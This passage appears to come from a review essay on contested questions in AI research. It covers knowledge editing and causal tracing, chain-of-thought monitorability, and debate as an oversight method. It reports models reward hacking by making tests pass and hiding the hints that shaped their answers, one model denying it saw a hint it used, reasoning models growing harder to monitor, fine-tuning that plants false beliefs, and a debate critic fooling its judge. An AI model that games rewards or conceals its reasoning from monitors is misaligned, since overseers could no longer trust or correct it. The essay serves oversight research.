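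Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together push the stream 4 units towards "Paris". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 units towards "Rome" could change the answer without altering the original fact. ROME searches for whatever value will produce the new answer, so its success shows that layer 6 can influence the answer, but not that layer 6 stored the old one.

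Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They did not test this explanation, and they found it somewhat surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

The problem also affects research on truthfulness. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, re-examined an experiment in which researchers had made a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Those researchers had chosen the heads on which probes best separated true answers from false ones. With the original method, the chosen heads worked far better than random heads, but this was weaker evidence that truthfulness was located there than it looked, because the method calculated the shifts from the same activations that had identified the heads.

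When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible shifts for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They then tried 24 single heads at random, and five were just as effective. This is a clear example of an edit that works very well without showing that its location is special, though it covers only one behaviour in one model, and the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores.

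### Implied facts and repeated edits

The edits were also shallower than the early examples suggested. According to *But is it really in Rome*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome only when the prompt named the tower. The model brought up the Colosseum when given a prompt about Rome that didn't name the tower, and it still brought up the Eiffel Tower when given a prompt about Paris. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction.

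Larger tests showed similar gaps. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) reports that editing methods often failed to update related facts, and that simply putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. *MQuAKE* (2023) tested edited models on questions that require chaining several facts together. The models did much worse on chains of three or four facts than on chains of two.

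Some of the reported success came from lenient testing. Standard tests fed the model the correct answer's earlier tokens as it wrote, and cut its output off at the length of the correct answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed these aids and had a language model judge the whole answer. Average success for six methods on Llama 2 7B was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. ROME reached 58.5%, but a form of fine-tuning reached 61.1%.

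Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models handle negation. If an edit changes an actress's mother tongue from French to English, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On one dataset, MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads edits over several layers, produced the new answer for 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. In another of their negation tests, MEMIT gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated prompts, so they overstate the result when they describe all nine methods they tested as collapsing on all four datasets. MEMIT's score on Qwen2.5 7B also fell, from 93.4% on ordinary prompts to 37.3%, when they asked the model whether the edited statement was true or false.

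Fine-tuning is a much less precise method, but it can implant facts more deeply. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to convince Llama 3.3 70B of false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents consistent with it, mixed with ordinary web text. The model often used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended it in debate. AlphaEdit, a more recent method in the ROME tradition, mostly failed at this. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, since the researchers had to break long descriptions into the single-sentence edits it accepts. Fine-tuning also worked less well on blatantly false claims, such as a new law of gravity. Still, the results show that researchers can often change what a model treats as true without first finding where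 the old belief is stored.

These methods also handled repeated edits poorly, though later methods do considerably better. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT gradually damaged a model's other knowledge, then caused a sudden collapse after about 1,400 edits. Part of ROME's instability came from calculating keys inconsistently, and *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) describes a corrected version that better preserves a model's abilities.

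The remaining problem seems to be largely that the edited weights keep growing. In one test in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), a standard measure of a matrix's size rose from about 106 to almost 21,000 over 10,000 edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a simple fix that rescales each new value to a size typical of the original model. With this fix, editing showed no clear decline over about 20,000 successive edits. This makes editing more practical, but it doesn't mean that the edits carry over to implied facts.

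### What tracing still shows

Hase and colleagues still accepted causal tracing as a description of how information moves through a model. They credited it with revealing the importance of early and middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, which is also the best token for ROME to edit on average. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the largest effects at that token in all four models tested. However, in GPT-J, a rule's formula and description traced to layers 2–4, while examples of the rule traced to layers 13–15, so even one piece of knowledge may not have a single location.

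Tracing individual facts to individual layers is less reliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced three wordings of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower to layers 16, 12 and 20.

Recent results are mixed on whether causal tracing helps choose where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and words with larger tracing effects. These results don't contradict the near-zero correlations in GPT-J, because they concern which parts of a model are good to edit in general, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's own trace predicts how well that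 fact can be edited.

An editor may not need to find the best layer for each fact, because one fixed layer can work nearly as well. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with using one well-chosen layer for all of them. On one GPT-2 XL test, the success rates were 100% and 98.7%. On a harder test, they were 89.0% and 82.6%, while the usual tracing method reached only 68.9%, so tracing does not always find the best fixed layer.

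### How widely researchers accepted the inference

Researchers commonly inferred where a fact was stored from a successful edit even before ROME. Hase and colleagues cite more than a dozen studies that checked a claimed location by intervening there. *But is it really in Rome* calls the ROME paper one of the most influential in the part of the alignment community that works with current kinds of AI, and reports that its limitations surprised many people there. Researchers had widely adopted the method and its reasoning, but the claim about storage was never fully settled. The same critique concluded that "we still don't really know where the knowledge is stored".

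The reopening has also been uneven. Some researchers now treat where a model recalls a fact and where to edit it as separate questions. But three years after Hase and colleagues' results, Datta and colleagues still describe tracing as a "widely adopted standard" for choosing layers. *Moir*, published in July 2026, uses tracing to choose layers and interprets one result as a sign of "highly localized factual storage".

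The old reasoning may persist because relying on it seldom makes edits much worse. In one test reported in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits succeeded 95.2% of the time at layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% at the last three layers. Someone who only wants a working edit would have little reason to notice that the explanation was wrong. Some researchers now avoid the problem by comparing layers directly. *Circuit-Diff* (September 2026) still starts from a causal trace, but it also tests eight candidate ranges of layers on the same 1,000 facts.

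## Whether a model's written reasoning can be used to monitor it

Probes, sparse autoencoders and causal tracing require access to a model's activations, but a chain of thought is in words, so a person or another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Opinion on whether this works has changed twice. In 2023 researchers showed that the written reasoning often leaves out what decided the answer. In 2025 researchers from most of the leading laboratories, including two who had helped show this, endorsed reading the reasoning as a safety measure. By the end of 2026 the newest models had become noticeably harder to monitor.

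### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

The best-known experiment comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without something in the prompt that favoured a particular answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two such biases as suggesting a wrong answer and reordering the options.

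One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence. In the normal version, the model wrote that Rooney is a footballer and shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and it correctly chose (B), plausible. In the biased version, the prompt began with example questions whose options the researchers had reordered so that the right answer was always (A). The model wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in American football or golf, and it chose (A), implausible. Only the run of (A)s had changed, but the model didn't mention it in its reasoning. Across 13 kinds of task, biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

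Reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changed. Suppose a model is working out 3 × 4 + 5 and the researchers change its first line to "3 × 4 = 15". A model that relies on its written reasoning will answer 20. If it still answers 17, it probably got there without relying on the written reasoning. The models relied on their reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks the larger models' reasoning was less faithful.

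In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried the hint experiment on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They looked only at cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and counted how often the reasoning mentioned it:

disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the study's result as 1–20%, which fits many of the individual tests but not these averages. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

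Other models have done much better. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an answer, drawn from 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer it gave the user in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. Overall, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 88% of cases and in the answer in about a third, so anyone who reads only the answers will miss most of these influences.

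These rates depend heavily on the model and the kind of hint, so written reasoning has no single faithfulness rate. Training also affects faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites one comparison of open models in which the training method predicted faithfulness better than size did, and an experiment in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10–14 points without reducing accuracy.

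The hint test itself is open to dispute. One 2025 paper stated in its title that chain of thought is not explainability. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a good defence of incomplete reasoning, since any short explanation leaves something out. But it doesn't defend the reasoning in the Rooney example, where the model made a false claim about football to support an answer it had reached for another reason.

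### Catching misbehaviour in 2025

Someone monitoring a model for safety needs to notice when it is about to do something harmful, which does not require a full explanation of every answer. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether written reasoning helps with this, using a reasoning model that was learning to do programming tasks. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, earning the reward without doing the intended work, for instance by getting tests to pass without fixing the code. A weaker model that read the reasoning caught far more of this than one that was given only the actions. The hacking was often easy to spot because the reasoning stated the plan openly.

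Baker and colleagues also advised developers not to reward or penalise the content of the reasoning, because it might then stop being informative.

Two other groups explained when to expect such openness. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that, for sufficiently difficult tasks, the written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation (as summarised in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2025). A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next token. For longer calculations, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor can read them too.

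METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion by changing the hint experiment. In the usual version, a model can use the hint simply by picking the suggested option. METR's hints took work to use, and the models nearly always wrote that work down. The earlier experiments had mostly tested influences that a model could follow without writing anything, where one would expect its written reasoning to be least informative.

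In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the method a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The paper's 41 authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere. They include Michael and Perez, half of the team behind the Rooney example, as well as Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who had been among the sceptics about interpretability in 2023. They agreed that the method was promising but might not last, which is about as close to agreement as the field gets. Developers could lose it by changing what they reward in training, or by adopting designs that let a model reason without words.

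### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

The 2023 and 2025 results were both correct, because they concerned different properties. Faithfulness is whether the model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reached its answer. Monitorability is whether someone can use the available evidence to determine something specific about the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. That evidence can include the model's actions and activations, but most of the dispute has been about its reasoning.

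Unfaithful reasoning can still be very useful to a monitor. For example, a model might give a false account of how it did some arithmetic but state clearly that it intends to tamper with the tests. Another model's reasoning might reflect its computation accurately but be unhelpful to a monitor because it is written in shorthand that nobody else can follow.

A low chance of disclosure at each step can also add up to a high chance of detection over a whole task. Suppose a model cheats on a task that takes 20 steps, and its reasoning has a 20% chance of mentioning the cheating at each step, which is poor by the standard of the hint experiments. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. With only three steps, it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real steps are not independent, since a model that leaves something out once may leave it out every time,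 so 99% is too optimistic. Still, the length of a model's reasoning can matter as much as how candid each sentence is.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes an easy way to track two parts of monitorability. A language model rates the reasoning's legibility (how easy it is to follow) and its coverage (how much of what is needed to reach the answer it contains). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) adds a third way monitoring can fail, which is that the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear and complete text. Developers can fix that with a better monitor, but a better monitor won't help if the information is missing from the text.

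### Harder to monitor in 2026

As late as March 2026, the evidence was encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. They struggled to do so, which meant they would probably also struggle to keep incriminating material out of it.

Six months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, reported that Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers repeated the test of control on chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

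The main tests of monitorability did not ask the models to hide anything. The model did a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what it had done. In some tests the researchers inserted a hint and asked whether it had influenced the answer. In others they asked which steps the model had taken to solve a problem, or whether its code contained a reward hack. They then scored the monitor by multiplying two rates:

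score = share of real cases it catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 even though it catches every real case, because it clears none of the innocent ones.

When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it scored lower for Astra than for Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It generally scored lower for Astra when it also saw the actions. The main cause was that Astra writes less, and its reasoning is more often empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed, and on several tests largely closed, when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of the same length.

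Astra's shorter reasoning helps explain the decline but does not make it much less serious. At the same medium effort setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. When the two are matched by length, Astra's reasoning is usually about as informative as Sol's, provided there is enough of it. But users choose a model's effort setting, not the length of its reasoning, so the comparison at the same setting is more relevant to anyone monitoring the model in use.

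Length does not explain everything, either. In one medical test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The Rooney problem was still present three years later in one of the world's most capable models.

Astra did better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and answers. On two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's answers more often mentioned the hint it had used. On another, Astra scored better only because it was worse at concealing a violation, which OpenAI does not count as progress.

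AISI tested how much models can do without writing any reasoning. Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. Both times are estimates, but estimation error can't explain a nearly sevenfold increase.

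Anthropic similarly found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey reports this in an update and gives it as one reason for the interpretability team's new priorities. AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

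Much of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told a model to control its reasoning or avoid detection, so it shows what models can do rather than what they tend to do. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. Recent models still struggle to keep specified content out of very long chains of thought, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning that a hard task requires. AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

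OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. Some of this difference could come from missed cases if the monitor is worse at detecting Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's. Missed cases probably do not explain most of the difference, because the serious flags mainly concern actions, such as deleting data without permission, that a monitor can often detect without reading the reasoning. They are a larger problem for subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work, where the actions alone look like honest mistakes.

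### An answer that expired

The other questions in interpretability reopened because researchers found that they had misread their evidence. GPT-J was the same model in the paper that introduced causal tracing and the one that challenged it. Sparse autoencoders were no worse at detecting harmful requests in 2025 than before, but nobody had compared them properly until then. In those cases, a better experiment in the first year could have given the later answer.

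The July 2025 answer was sound for the models it described, but it stopped applying when developers replaced them. Repeating the 2025 experiments on the same models should give the same results. GPT-6 Astra, which is hard to monitor, did not exist at the time. OpenAI ran the same tests on Sol and Astra, so a change in the tests cannot explain the difference between them.

The general claim that reasoning is informative when a task is too hard to do without it may well still be true. The practical claim was that the dangerous tasks are hard enough. Suppose some act of sabotage requires as much thought as a 20-minute maths problem. On AISI's figures, Astra might be able to do this without writing out its reasoning, but no earlier model AISI tested could have. This is only a rough guide, because planning sabotage is not much like competition maths. A plan that takes hours of thought would still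 be far beyond what Astra could do without writing, so monitoring should remain useful longest for the most complicated misbehaviour.

The causes also suggest that the decline is not limited to one model. In September, OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning, which Baker and colleagues had warned against, yet Astra's control over its reasoning had increased during reinforcement learning. In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examines how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control it. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written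 by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning.

Pachocki and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Better text prediction is one of the main things developers want from a larger model. If it also reduces the need for written reasoning, monitoring that reasoning will become less effective as models improve, even if nobody makes a mistake. Lanham and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2023, when they found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

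It would therefore be unfair to call the 2025 agreement premature, since Korbak and colleagues had evidence for the method and put the word "fragile" in their title. The risk was that people would keep depending on the answer after it stopped being true. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes this monitoring as OpenAI's main bet, quotes Pachocki as writing that the ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", and presents the combination as alarming. That seems right if the company has no adequate replacement, but regular testing did at least reveal the problem by the time of release.

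OpenAI is now looking into alternatives, including monitors that read activations. It also says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It has not said what the limit is, so outsiders cannot tell whether a future model has crossed it.

Developers may also be able to make the reasoning informative again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models for monitorability made their reasoning more faithful and improved monitorability in several settings, including on models where it had declined. Nobody has yet established whether these gains will last through further training, or as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

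## Debate as a training method: an obstacle reported in 2020 and answered in 2025

In most of the cases so far, researchers started out hopeful and later evidence gave them reasons for doubt. Debate, a proposed way of training AI systems, is an exception. In 2020 two researchers reported an obstacle they could not get around, and in 2025 a new theoretical result overcame part of it.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

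Developers train models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. This stops working when the answers are too hard for people to judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue about the answer. Each model gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

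Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each debater raises the objection that matters most. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's first answer.

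The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to be honest. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where the claim holds, and they reported a small one. The judge was an image classifier that was given six pixels of a handwritten digit. Having debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

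Their main reason for optimism came from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge working alone with limited time can answer only easy questions. With help from one powerful model, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the judge can get the right answer to any question in a much larger class called PSPACE, the questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time.

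For example, suppose Alice overstates the number of primes below a million by one. She has to say how many there are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to a half whose count is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

But Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The proof allows this because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

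### The obfuscated arguments problem

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the researchers introduced a form of cross-examination to pin the meaning down. The one trick that no rule change stopped was building a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate.

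They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, as far as either debater can tell, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, her first claim is wrong. If A is true, her second is wrong, because F is false. Bob therefore knows that exactly one claim is wrong but cannot tell which.

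Alice can split each claim again with a slightly more careful version of the same trick, so that exactly one of the resulting claims is still false. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, and each looks 99.9% likely to be true. If Bob guesses, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one.

The judge could check some of the claims at random, but ten checks would miss the flaw 99% of the time. If the judge initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being sound, ten checks that found no flaw would raise that to only 50.2%.

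Honest arguments can be long too, so distrusting long arguments doesn't solve the problem. A dishonest Bob could claim that one of the 1,024 steps in a good argument must be wrong and that he can't tell which. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, some honest arguments had around 30 steps with less than half written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

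They concluded that the original hope had been "overly optimistic". If debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or if many flaws would be needed to make its conclusion false. For example, if the conclusion could be false only when at least a quarter of the 1,024 steps were wrong, ten random checks of an argument with that many errors would find one about 94% of the time. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

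The evidence for the problem was weaker than the reasoning behind it. Barnes and Christiano said they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, but when a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The general worry also predated the experiments. Their new finding was that people could produce these arguments in ordinary language and make them look honest.

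### Slower theory and easier experiments

Theoretical work on the rules of debate slowed considerably but did not stop. In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed two main contributions to the design of debate protocols, one from 2018 and one from 2024. A reader of *Debate update* asked whether the problem explained an apparent decline of interest in amplification, a related method that also breaks hard questions into easier ones. The question is a sign that interest fell, but it doesn't establish the cause.

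*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) introduced rules under which an honest debater with realistic computing power can always win. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (June 2024) points out that such an argument can be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. Exploring only part of the argument would take less work, but natural ways of doing so bring back the obfuscated arguments problem.

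Meanwhile, experiments became more encouraging. One- and two-turn debates had not significantly helped judges answer questions about stories they couldn't read, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that longer debates between people did help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues then used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a science-fiction story. The judge, who could not, had to choose between two answers to a question about it, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

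| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judge's accuracy, while making the consultant more persuasive reduced it. This lends some support to the idea that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood.

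*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, covers a wider range of tasks and draws more cautious conclusions. Debate again beat consultancy, but they called consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is so often wrong. Judges using debate did not do significantly better than a judge answering without the article, or as well as a judge who had it. Either result would have been strong evidence for debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further by training the debaters to win, which also improved the judge's accuracy.

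None of this addressed the obstacle reported in 2020. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge read the whole debate, which ran to at most 900 words, and the debaters' only advantage was access to the story. A debater could expose a lie by quoting the relevant passage, and a tool checked that quotations were genuine. An obfuscated argument works only when the honest debater can't find its flaw, and an honest debater can usually find the flaw in an argument about a short story.

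### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the problem down, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer to the question is yes.
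2. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice earns a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate. She then earns more by catching Bob's mistakes. Suppose Bob said a claim was 70% likely, but his probabilities for its parts imply 90%. If Alice had said 70% was too low, she gains in proportion to the 0.2 difference, and if she had said it was too high, she loses the same amount. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces Bob's new estimate. Later rounds count for more, so Bob can't profit from lying early and correcting himself later.

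In the example with 1,024 claims, Bob can say that F is false, that exactly one claim at the bottom is wrong, and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. His estimates are consistent from round to round, so Alice earns nothing along the way. At the bottom, he gives the remaining claim a probability of 1,023/1,024. If Alice says that this is too low, she will probably be right and gain 1/1,024. But there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the claim is the false one, and then she loses 1,023/1,024. Her average gain is zero, so the dishonest debater no longer benefits from the fact that neither of them can find the flaw.

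### What the proof requires

The same estimates cause a problem when Alice is honest. If F is true and all 1,024 claims are correct, a dishonest Bob can still say that one of them is wrong. Alice can catch him, but she gains only 1/1,024 per debate, so detecting the difference during training would take roughly a thousand debates.

To avoid this, Alice's argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can cause only a small error in the conclusion. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most *ε*, his probability for the conclusion can be off by at most *ρ × ε*, where *ρ* measures how sensitive the argument is. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be right has a *ρ* of 100. Now suppose Alice's argument is that a drug works if most studies find that it does, and two-thirds of them find this. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong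 to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is only 4, however many studies there are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim can earn a guaranteed reward whatever Bob does. They also prove that for any dishonest strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward lower, even if her argument is unstable. Stability therefore affects how useful the method is, but a dishonest Alice can't defeat the method by using an unstable argument. The drawback is that the method also rejects some true answers.

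The second guarantee has two practical weaknesses. Bob's reply need not take much more computing power than Alice's strategy if each claim has only two or three parts, but the bound on that computing power grows eightfold with each extra part. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing that strategy requires the right answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

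The theorem in the original 2025 preprint was also wrong, because its definition of stability did not support the proof. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, keeps the main idea.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If the argument is too sensitive to errors, Bob points this out and she loses. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part. If Alice is lying, each pick has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of being another lie.

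With five rounds and a *ρ* of 4, a debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so about 4,700 debates would catch it 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would require examining about 9.5 billion parts. In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question and against any opponent, whereas the 2025 protocol guarantees this only on average and when Bob can adapt to Alice.

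Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking people questions. This proves that Barnes and Christiano's worry was correct for long arguments in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might handle mathematical claims separately, by writing proofs that a computer can check.

### Criticism and the first training experiments

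When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes was among the first to respond. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title a bit misleading and said the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post. She thought a judge could always be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same.

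That objection is largely right. The new protocols accept an honest argument only if it is stable, and most of the hard cases from 2020 were not. But to turn "reject anything suspicious" into a training method, someone had to define "suspicious" and show that debaters can't gain by breaking the rule, and the 2025 work did both. Irving agreed with Barnes that better experiments were needed, saying that those since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem.

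The first attempt to train models with the protocol, reported in Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), failed. It used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative or near zero. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say it is not merely a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish that, because small models that can't break a question into relevant parts would fail under almost any rules. They did not test obfuscated arguments and do not regard the result as a refutation.

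A simpler form of debate has worked better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes 2026 work at Google DeepMind that trained models on competition maths with another language model as the judge. When one model trained alone, it learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its true accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding an opponent to criticise its solutions raised peak accuracy, closing about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

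The critic also learned to fool the judge. It wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that did not limit the length of its criticism. Such manipulation of the judge is a more immediate problem than obfuscation. No theorem about debate rules it out, because the theorems assume that human judgement is reliable on simple questions.

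How well debate works also depends on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was capable enough. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped people but had mixed effects on weaker models. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

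### Whether the question had closed

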